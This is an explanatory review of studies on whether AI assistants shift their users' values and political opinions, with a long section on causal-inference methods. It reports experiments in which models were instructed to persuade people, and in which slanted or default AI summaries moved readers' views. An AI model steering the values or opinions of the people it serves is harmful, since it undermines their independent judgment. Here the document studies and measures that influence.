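| Assistant | Shift toward personal focus | Distance from the three-assistant average | Shift after adjusting for first-round scores | Direction on the value circle |
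|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | +0.05 | +0.45 | 300° |
| Claude | +0.38 | +0.01 | +0.38 | 298° |
| Gemini | +0.31 | −0.06 | +0.39 | 290° |

Most of the shift was common to all three assistants. It averaged 0.375 points across them, and none differed from that average by more than 0.07. Their order also changed when the researchers adjusted for first-round scores, which put Gemini slightly ahead of Claude.

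The second-round shifts differ between assistants by at most 0.117 points. Rahman and colleagues give the largest gap as 0.145, but that is the range of the third-round estimates. Both figures are far below the minimum detectable effect of 0.372. The study would have needed about 500 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.117 points.

By the third round, the three groups were within 0.09 points of the control group on personal focus. But people who had chatted, especially with ChatGPT or Gemini, now varied less than the control group in how strongly they ranked some values above others. The three assistants did not differ significantly on this either.

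The shared shift may come from extra thinking time rather than from the assistants' own values. Chatting added a median of 3.7 minutes to the second round, and a few more minutes of thinking about someone's career might make anyone's ambitions more prominent. The extra time matters less when comparing assistants with each other, because all three chat groups took similar amounts of time.

#### Comparing directions on the value circle

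Two assistants could raise personal focus equally while moving people toward different values, for example one toward independence and the other toward power. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared the direction of value change as well as its size. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The researchers put openness to change at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, conservation at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°. Personal focus lies at 315°, halfway between self-enhancement and openness.

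A group's average change can then be drawn as an arrow. If Δ means the change between rounds, the arrow's two coordinates are

a = (ΔOC − ΔCO) / 2

b = (ΔST − ΔSE) / 2

The arrow's length is √(a² + b²). For ChatGPT's users, a was about 0.21 and b about −0.36, so the arrow was 0.41 points long and pointed to 300°, between self-enhancement and personal focus. The other two arrows pointed almost the same way, and all three directions fell within a range of 10.4°.

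The shuffling test described earlier found no evidence that the assistants moved people in different directions, since 22% of the shuffles produced a span that small or smaller. But fairly large differences could have gone undetected, because each arrow's direction was uncertain by about 20° either way. A rough calculation from those margins suggests that the arrows would have had to span about 35° to differ significantly. For example, the test could have missed the difference if one assistant had moved people straight toward self-enhancement and another had moved them in a direction two-thirds of the way from there to personal focus.

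The researchers probably also made the assistants more alike by instructing all three models to help people think, without recommending a choice or arguing for any value. An ordinary user who asks whether to take a job may get an answer that leans one way, and the directional test needs assistants whose answers lean in different ways.

### Traces of the conversation in people's advice

Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with that participant's own conversation and with a matched conversation that someone else had with the same model about the same dilemma. For each conversation, they calculated the share of content words in the advice that also appeared in the assistant's messages.

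The share was higher for a participant's own conversation, by 6.5 percentage points for ChatGPT, 6.8 for Claude and 5.2 for Gemini. Scores for similarity of meaning showed the same pattern. The longest run of content words that the advice shared with the conversation averaged about one and a half words, so people were not copying whole sentences.

The comparison removes the effects of the topic and of a model's usual vocabulary, but not the participant's influence on the conversation. Someone already worried about the partner's unhappiness might have asked about it, leading the assistant to discuss it. The same worry would appear in their advice even if the assistant had added nothing. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking people to draft their advice before the conversation, then looking only at the ideas they added afterwards.

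The comparison also can't isolate the influence of one company's assistant, because both conversations came from the same model. A researcher could instead compare the advice a Claude user gives with two conversations that other people had about the same dilemma, one with Claude and one with ChatGPT. If the advice were consistently closer to the Claude conversation, it would contain something specific to Claude. The user could not have caused the resemblance by steering the conversation, because they took no part in either one.

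Another of the study's results suggests that any such trace would be faint. Rahman and colleagues placed all 200 pieces of second-round advice on a two-dimensional map by meaning. The dilemma explained 81% of the variation in where the advice fell. Which assistant people had used, or whether they had read the fixed text, explained 0.6%, no more than would be expected by chance. However, a two-dimensional map loses a lot of detail, which could have hidden a small but consistent difference.

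### The step that both experiments left out

Hewitt and colleagues did not compare people's changes with the six models' ratings of the proposals, and Rahman and colleagues did not compare their participants' changes with the assistants' answers to the values questionnaire. The experiments could therefore show whether users of different assistants moved apart, but not whether they moved toward their own assistant's positions.

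This omission makes even the shared movement hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people moved toward personal focus because commercial models lean toward the values of rich Western societies. The advice study by Jeripity Venkata supports this, since all three of its models gave more individualist advice than local surveys would predict. But in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, all six models scored below zero on power, which is part of self-enhancement, and above zero on benevolence, which is part of self-transcendence. By that measure, users moved away from the models' values. The assistants' answers to the same questionnaire would help to show whether users moved toward the assistants' values or away from them.

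The same audit allows a rough check of whether users moved toward the particular positions of their assistant. In the audit, Claude scored lower than the GPT models on security, which is part of conservation. If that difference influenced users, Claude's users should have moved further from conservation than ChatGPT's. Openness rose relative to conservation by about 0.37 points among Claude's users and 0.41 among ChatGPT's. This difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction, but it is much smaller than the margin of error. The audit also used earlier versions of the models and a different method, so the comparison provides almost no evidence either way.

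Hewitt and colleagues have published data that would support a much better test. A researcher could ask the six models to rate the 65 proposals, work out each model's distinctive stances, and check whether its users had moved toward them. About 3,070 people discussed policy with a model. If the models' stances typically lie 1 point from their average on the scale from 0 to 10, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift toward a model's stances equal to 6% of that distance, even counting each person only once.

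If the typical distance is only 0.3 points, the smallest detectable pull rises to about 20%. The reanalysis would also depend on whether researchers can still use those versions and whether the models will rate the proposals. But it would cost much less than a new trial.

Personality research has come closer to comparing people's scores with the assistant's own. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* that an AI's personality traits can change how users see themselves. Rahman and colleagues describe the result as a shift in people's self-reported personality toward the chatbot's traits.

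The same reasoning would apply to personality traits, though they are not values. Someone who describes themselves as friendlier after talking with a friendly chatbot might have done so after any pleasant conversation. The evidence would be stronger if chatbots with different traits moved people in different directions.

### When the models argue for the same side

Assistants can also differ in how well they argue, even when they take the same position. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by telling models to persuade people. In November 2025, 6,157 participants gave their views on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Most then talked with a model that argued against their view, while a control group did not.

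The researchers gave the models two sets of instructions, one to persuade the person and the other to do so with information. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with the control group.

| Model | Both instructions combined | Simple instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
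| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable, with Claude first and Grok last. The ranking was the same for both issues, and the 6-point gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage is about three times its standard error. Claude also ranked first on both issues in an earlier round with 12,988 people, which used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

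But the models' ranking by persuasiveness depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the simple instruction and the least persuasive when told to use information. One possible reason is that GPT-5 urged people to take action, such as calling their state representative, much more often under the simple instruction. People changed their opinions more in conversations with more of these appeals. But the researchers did not assign the appeals at random, so the appeals may not have caused the larger changes.

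These results concern how strongly an assistant influences its users, not the direction in which it moves them. In the model used so far, all assistants close the same fraction of the gap for the same amount of use. Suppose that A closes 25% of it and B closes 15%, that both have a stance of 8, and that their users start at 5. A's users will end at 5.75 and B's at 5.45, so the two groups move apart even though the assistants have the same stance. A difference between users of different assistants is therefore not enough to show a directional match, and researchers need to check whether the differences follow the assistants' stances across many items.

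All the models moved more people when they argued for the two policies than when they argued against them. Claude, for example, added 26.2 points when arguing for them and 11.8 when arguing against. Opponents of the policies heard the arguments for them and supporters heard the arguments against, so supporters may have been harder to move. Alternatively, models may argue better for liberal positions, as GPT-4o seemed to do in the voice experiment. In that case, an assistant with a conservative stance might move users less than an equally distinctive liberal one.

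Hewitt and colleagues tested four of the same models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and found no overall difference between them. One reason may be that people who want a discussion partner give a model few chances to use its skill at persuasion. Another may be sample size, since the November experiment had about 600 people for each combination of model and issue, while the other study had about 43 for each model and topic. A gap of a few points between models would be much easier to detect with the larger sample.

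### A default answer compared with Wikipedia

An assistant can favor one side without anyone telling it to persuade. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. According to Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,912 people to read either Wikipedia's accounts or GPT-4o's summaries, then asked for their views on strikes and on using school curricula to promote social justice.

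On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and people who read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. The request to GPT-4o was neutral and the summaries were accurate, so the difference probably came from framing and emphasis. The researchers compared separate groups of readers, so they did not observe a change in the same people.

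A tenth of a point is small, and the researchers chose obscure events because people have weaker opinions about them. The result still matters for the causal explanation behind the directional test, because most users ask for information more often than for a debate. But the study compared one assistant with Wikipedia, not with other assistants. If Claude and Gemini wrote similar summaries, their readers would probably shift in the same way, and the influence would count as common drift.

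Other participants read summaries that GPT-4o had written with a deliberate slant. Dolan reports that the liberal versions moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative versions mainly moved people who were already conservative. If two assistants took the same stance, one assistant's users could therefore move clearly toward it while the other's barely moved, depending on who those users were.

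### Newer versions and larger differences

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. The history study used GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Rahman and colleagues used newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini than the policy experiment did, but the companies have since released others. Audits described earlier covered GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

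Newer versions might differ more, at least on some subjects. When the Convovo researchers forced Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to choose candidates, the two models nearly always picked opposite parties. An experiment could use that contrast without asking for voting advice. Both models could be given a neutral request to summarise the same disputed events, and independent judges could score how far each summary leaned left or right. If the summaries' leanings shifted readers' views, Grok's readers should move right relative to GPT's readers on events where Grok's summary leaned further right, and left on any where it leaned further left.

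## How much a match should raise confidence in a causal claim

If a researcher runs the directional test on a large survey of ordinary users and finds a match that grows with dose, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that assistants change people's values should become more confident that they do. How much more depends on how often the same result would appear if assistants had no influence. Statisticians, epidemiologists and evaluation researchers have each argued that such results are hard to produce by accident.

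### Biases that cancel and biases that remain

Paul Rosenbaum (2006) gives the most exact argument in *Differential effects and generic biases in observational studies*. For two treatments that people choose for themselves, he compares people who took only one with people who took only the other. A hidden bias is generic if it promotes both treatments similarly, and differential if it promotes one more than the other. The comparison removes generic biases, even unmeasured ones, but not differential ones.

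One of his examples is the finding that people who regularly take anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, are less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. The drugs may not be the reason, because people in the early stages of the disease may notice pain less and so take fewer painkillers. But they should then also take less acetaminophen (paracetamol), which relieves pain but isn't an anti-inflammatory. One study found that Alzheimer's was about half as common among people who took only anti-inflammatory drugs as among people who took only other painkillers. Noticing pain less can't explain this difference unless it lowers ibuprofen use much more than acetaminophen use.

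Choosing an assistant can also involve two decisions, whether to use AI heavily and which product to use. Rosenbaum calls this kind of model a preference tree. Let τ_i be the chance that person i becomes a heavy user, and let ζ_A and ζ_B be the chances that a heavy user picks A or B. If hidden traits affect only the first decision, then

P(i uses A) / P(i uses B) = (τ_i × ζ_A) / (τ_i × ζ_B) = ζ_A / ζ_B

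Since τ_i cancels, A's heavy users and B's heavy users should have the same mix of hidden traits. Suppose half of a population is restless, and restless people's values change more whether or not they use AI. Restless people have an 80% chance of becoming heavy users and settled people have a 20% chance. Among heavy users, 60% of the restless and 60% of the settled choose A. Then 80% of A's heavy users are restless, as are 80% of B's, but only 20% of everyone else. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would therefore be badly misleading, but comparing A's heavy users with B's would be fair.

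If restlessness also affects which assistant people choose, some bias returns. Suppose 75% of restless heavy users choose A, while the figure for settled ones stays at 60%. Restless people then make up 83% of A's heavy users and 71% of B's, a difference of 12 percentage points, compared with about 60 points between heavy users and everyone else.

Rosenbaum shows how this works for traits that researchers did measure, using a study of births in Washington, D.C. Among mothers who regularly used neither crack nor marijuana during pregnancy, 22% smoked cigarettes, compared with 100% of those who used only marijuana and 92% of those who used only crack. Comparing the marijuana and crack groups therefore removes most of the difference in smoking. It removes less of the difference in prenatal care, which was late or absent for 10% of the mothers who used neither drug, 27% of the marijuana group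 and 48% of the crack group. The marijuana group had only 11 mothers, so its figures are rough.

The comparison also removes any effect that the two treatments share. If crack and marijuana did equal harm, the difference between the two groups would be zero. For the same reason, the directional test cannot detect influence common to all assistants.

Rosenbaum also calculates how strong a differential bias would have to be to explain a result. He uses fatal crashes in which only one of the two people in the front seats wore a seat belt and only one died. The car's speed and the state of the road were the same for both people. If it had made no difference which of them wore the belt, about 129 unbelted drivers would have died, but 189 did. A hidden trait that tripled the odds that the driver was the one wearing the belt would not be enough to explain this difference (p would be at most 0.043),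 but one that quadrupled them could be.

A similar calculation is possible for a directional match. In the earlier four-item example, the gap between A's and B's users was 2 points among heavy users and 0.8 points among light users, so it was 1.2 points larger with heavier use. Suppose a hidden trait, not the assistants, produced that 1.2-point difference. If the trait is 30 percentage points more common among A's heavy users than among B's, but only 10 points more common among A's light users, it would have to move the people who have it by 1.2 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 6 points during the study. No group in the example changed by more than 5 points on any item. The trait would also have to move people up on the items where A's stance is higher than B's and down where it is lower.

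### Why a detailed prediction counts for more

Another argument concerns which values move. *The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One is specificity, meaning that an exposure is associated with one or a few diseases rather than many. Hill's example was nickel refiners, who had high rates of lung and nose cancer but not of other serious illnesses.

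Many epidemiologists reject this idea because one cause can have many effects. Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, describes a 1950s sceptic who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer because smokers also had high rates of so many other diseases. Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland's textbook called the specificity criterion "useless and misleading", and *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* reports that epidemiologists widely consider it weak or irrelevant.

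Blanchard replies that Hill treated specificity as a helpful sign but not a requirement. He argues that it helps because the usual hidden causes in epidemiology, such as poverty, education and attitudes to health, affect many diseases at once. If one of them produced the link between an exposure and a disease, the exposure should be linked to many other diseases too. He borrows an example from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss. If people who wear bicycle helmets have fewer head injuries only because they ride more carefully, they should have fewer injuries of every kind. If the helmets protect them, the difference should appear only in head injuries.

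People's values also change for reasons with broad effects, such as a new job, the birth of a child or a frightening year of news. These would probably change the values of A's users on many items, including ones on which all assistants agree. If A's heavy users differ from other heavy users only on items where A differs from other assistants, a broad cause is a less likely explanation. However, some of the traits that make people prefer Claude to Gemini may have narrow effects. Nobody has evidence about those traits comparable to epidemiologists' extensive evidence that poverty harms health in many ways.

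A lack of specificity is not strong evidence against influence. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report noted that tobacco smoke contains many substances, so it would not be surprising if smoking caused several diseases. An assistant also has a tone, a memory and a habit of praising people, and any of these might change values in ways that its stances would not predict. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who thought specificity more useful for narrow processes than for variables that combine many characteristics. An assistant's stance on one question is much narrower than total AI use, which combines many characteristics, so the argument from specificity suits the directional test better than a comparison of heavy and light users.

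The evaluation researcher William Trochim developed a more general version of the argument, which he says the psychologist Donald Campbell had anticipated. His *Pattern Matching for Construct Validity* describes how researchers work out the pattern a theory predicts across several measurements and compare it with the pattern they observe. Trochim likens a complex prediction to a "unique fingerprint" because it is usually hard to think of another sensible theory that would make the same prediction.

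*Pattern Matching, Validity, and Conceptualization in Program Evaluation* (Trochim, 1985) illustrates the idea with two research designs, which the directional test combines. In the first, researchers measure one outcome that a programme should change and another that it should not. In the directional test, the second kind of outcome is the items on which all the assistants agree, where their users should not differ. In the other design, two groups get treatments that should push the same outcome in opposite directions, as assistants with opposite stances should do to their users' values.

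Trochim notes that a match supports every theory that predicts the same pattern, including theories the researcher hasn't considered. Rosenbaum warns that certain combinations of hidden biases can also produce the predicted pattern.

*A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology* (Scriven, 2008) describes a way to search for those other theories. Michael Scriven proposed it in the 1970s as the modus operandi method, named after the characteristic way a criminal works. An investigator lists the possible causes of an event and the traces each would leave, then keeps only the causes whose traces are all present. When Scriven helped evaluate aid to very poor farmers in East Africa, he and his colleagues looked for more than a dozen other reasons the farmers might have become better off, including good weather, higher milk prices and money sent home by relatives.

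The earlier table of rival explanations can serve as a list of other possible causes of a match between users' values and an assistant's positions. If the assistant did influence its users, there should be further evidence besides the match. Users' values should start to move after they begin using the assistant, move more on subjects they discuss with it, and change direction if a new version reverses its stance. The movement should also appear in interviews as well as online surveys.

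Scriven's method is harder to apply here than in a murder case. The list of causes may be incomplete, as he acknowledges. The traces are also faint. A pull of one point on a 100-point scale shows up only in averages over many people, and a small study could easily miss it, so it would be a mistake to reject a cause because one trace is missing. It makes more sense to ask how likely each result would be with and without influence.

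### What a hidden cause would have to do

A hidden cause can produce a match that grows with use only if it is linked to people's choice of assistant, especially among heavy users. It must also move those people's values up on issues where their assistant's stance is above average and down on issues where it is below.

It is implausible that a single trait both attracts people to an assistant and moves their values toward its distinctive positions if those positions cover many unrelated subjects. Suppose assistant A puts safety above privacy, ambition above family duty, and animal welfare above medical research, and favours looser planning rules. It's hard to think of a trait that would attract people to A and move them in all four directions. If values on ten such items moved independently, with an equal chance of either direction on each, all ten would move in A's direction only once in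 1,024 times. But if the items consist of five about politics that always move together and five about family that always move together, the chance is one in four.

A hidden cause can much more easily produce a match between users' values and their assistant's if the assistants differ mainly in being more left-wing or right-wing, as the autocomplete experiments illustrated. Grok and GPT differed in this way in their choice of election candidates. People on the left and right also tend to differ on security and universalism, although differences in the weight that assistants give to those values look less political.

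Many cases will lie in between. Suppose a study has twelve items, scored so that higher answers are more conservative. A's distinctive stance is +5 on nine items and −5 on three. For reasons unrelated to A, its heavy users become 1 point more conservative on everything, compared with other heavy users. The slope of their movement on A's distinctive stances is

(9 × 5 × 1 − 3 × 5 × 1) / (12 × 25) = 30 / 300 = 0.10

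This equals the match in the earlier worked example, although A has influenced nobody. The researcher can prevent the error by allowing for a separate overall left-right shift among each assistant's users and looking for a match in what remains. For A, this means subtracting its average stance of +2.5 from its stance on each item, which leaves +2.5 on nine items and −7.5 on three. This removes the false match, but it also removes a quarter of the information, because the sum of the squared stances falls from 300 to 225.

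If A's stance had been +5 on all twelve items, the subtraction would have left nothing, and no analysis of those items could have separated A's influence from a general move to the right among its users. A researcher can check for this before surveying anyone, because the calculation needs only the assistants' stances.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is the chance of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

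The table below shows a reader's confidence in the claim that AI assistants change their users' values. The reader starts at 50%, and the first row raises that to 62%. Each of the other three rows starts separately from 62%. All the probabilities are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Result | Chance if assistants change values | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
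|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users changed more than light users | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Next, a match in a panel without random assignment | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 83% |
| Or a match after a forced model change | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 94% |
| Or no match in the panel | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 44% |

The dose result, which compares heavy and light users, adds little confidence because the two groups may well change differently even if AI has no influence. A match in the panel, a survey that follows the same people over time, is stronger evidence. But because people chose their own assistants, a match would still have a 20% chance of appearing without any influence, well above the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

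A forced model change makes a false match less likely because users don't decide when a company replaces its model. *Isolation in the Construction of Natural Experiments* (2014) used similar reasoning to study how having another child affects mothers' employment. Women who have another child may work less because they already had different plans for work, so the paper compared mothers of twins with mothers of a single child who had similar fertility and education histories. Mothers of twins worked only about 5% less for an additional child. Plans for work affect whether a woman becomes pregnant, but hardly affect whether she then has twins. Similarly, people's traits may explain why they use A, but can't easily explain why their values changed direction when A's stance did.

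Such a study can also miss a real effect, because comparing two periods makes the estimate noisier. The table therefore lists its chance of finding a match if influence is real as 0.5 rather than 0.6. The ratio is still much higher, mainly because a match would rarely appear without influence.

The same ratios lead to different conclusions depending on the reader's initial confidence in the causal claim. Someone who began at 10% would reach 35% after the dose result and the panel match, or 64% after the dose result and a match that followed a model change.

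### When a missing match is informative

Failing to find a match is informative only if the study would probably have found one when influence was real. The next table varies how likely the study is to find a match if assistants change users' values. The chance of a false match stays at 0.2, and each calculation starts from the 62% that followed the dose result. These numbers are also invented.

| Chance of a match if assistants change values | Ratio for a match | Confidence after a match | Ratio for no match | Confidence after no match |
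|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 62% | 1 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 67% | 0.94 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 83% | 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 88% | 0.06 | 9% |

When assistants share nearly all their stances, a study is close to the top row. Users of different assistants will look alike whether or not AI influences them, so neither result should change anyone's mind. False matches would also be less likely, because selection could produce them only on the few distinctive stances, but both ratios would still approach 1. Small samples have a similar effect. The experiments with commercial assistants were too small to detect modest differences between products, so their failure to find any is weak evidence against influence.

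The bottom row needs more care, because even a very large study may have less than a 95% chance of finding a match if assistants change values. They might influence people only in ways they all share. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that any influence is entirely shared. In that case, a match would appear only by mistake, with a chance of 0.2. The chance of finding no match, if assistants change values, is then

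0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275

Dividing by 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.34, so the reader's confidence falls from 62% to 35%, not to 9%. The large study would be strong evidence against a pull toward distinctive stances, but much weaker evidence against influence in general. Researchers who report a null result should therefore state which of these claims it counts against and the smallest pull their study could have detected.

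### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one is calculated given the results already counted. The 83% in the first table assumes that, if the assistant has no influence, a match is just as likely whether or not heavy users changed more than light users. That may be false, because one hidden cause can produce both results. For example, if heavy users write their survey answers with their assistant, they may appear to change more and to move toward its stances.

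Suppose that when the assistant has no influence, false matches appear only in studies that also find a dose effect. Half of no-influence studies find a dose effect and a fifth find a false match, so the chance of a false match given a dose effect is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the chance of a true match stays at 0.6, the ratio for the match falls from 3 to 1.5, and the reader's confidence should end at 71% rather than 83%.

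Repeating the same study causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the same kind of person chooses A in every country, a second and third panel in other countries would probably find a match even if A influenced nobody. Three such panels, each with a ratio of 3, should therefore raise confidence from 62% to less than the 98% they seem to justify. Rosenbaum makes this point about seat belts. If drivers who wear them are more cautious in Rome, they are probably more cautious in Montana and Tokyo too, so repeating a study there repeats its bias. He concludes that another observational study reduces uncertainty about hidden biases only if it addresses something that earlier ones didn't.

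A study of a model change adds new evidence because it rules out steady drift among the people who chose A, but other rival explanations remain. If participants write their survey answers with A, those answers will follow A's new stance as soon as the company replaces the model. A match in the panel and a match after the change could then both be misleading for the same reason. The ratio of 10 is reasonable only if the researcher has ruled this out, for instance by interviewing people in person. If both studies follow the same users on the same items, it's safer to rely on the better one than to multiply 3 by 10.

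### Reading the four combinations

A study that measures both dose and direction can have four outcomes. In the table, a dose effect means that, on average, heavy users across all assistants changed differently from light users. A match counts only if it grows with dose. The last column uses the first table's invented numbers and assumes a starting confidence of 50% and independent dose and direction results.

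| Dose effect | Match | Reading | Confidence that assistants change values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fits influence that is partly shared and partly specific to each assistant; a hidden cause would have to affect both dose and choice of assistant | 83% |
| Yes | No | Fits shared influence, but also selection into heavy use | 44% |
| No | Yes | Fits assistants that pull their users in different directions, so that the average hardly moves | 55% |
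| No | No | Counts against influence if the study was precise and the assistants differed; otherwise says little | 17% |

The 55% confidence for a match without a dose effect is probably too low. The calculation counts the missing dose effect as evidence against influence, but if different assistants pull their users in opposite directions, the average movement across all users should be small even when the assistants do influence them.

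A dose effect without a match is the hardest result to interpret. Suppose all assistants have a stance of 70 on an item, users start at 50, and heavy use closes a tenth of the gap. Heavy users of every assistant will then rise 2 points more than light users. Now suppose assistants have no influence, but people in fast-changing jobs both use AI heavily and become more concerned about the issue. Heavy users of every assistant could again rise 2 points more. In the earlier model of users' movement, both effects add to b_j, the common drift on that item, so comparing assistants can't separate them.

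Randomly assigning people different amounts of use would separate the assistants' influence from selection into heavy use. Without such a trial, a researcher can check the direction of the common drift across many items. If the assistants' shared stances influence users, heavy users should move further toward those stances than light users do, rising on items where the stances are above users' starting average and falling where they are below it. Selection would produce that pattern only if the people who use AI most were already moving toward the views that assistants share. That is possible if they are mostly young professionals whose views resemble those in the models' training, so researchers would still need the earlier checks on age and occupation.
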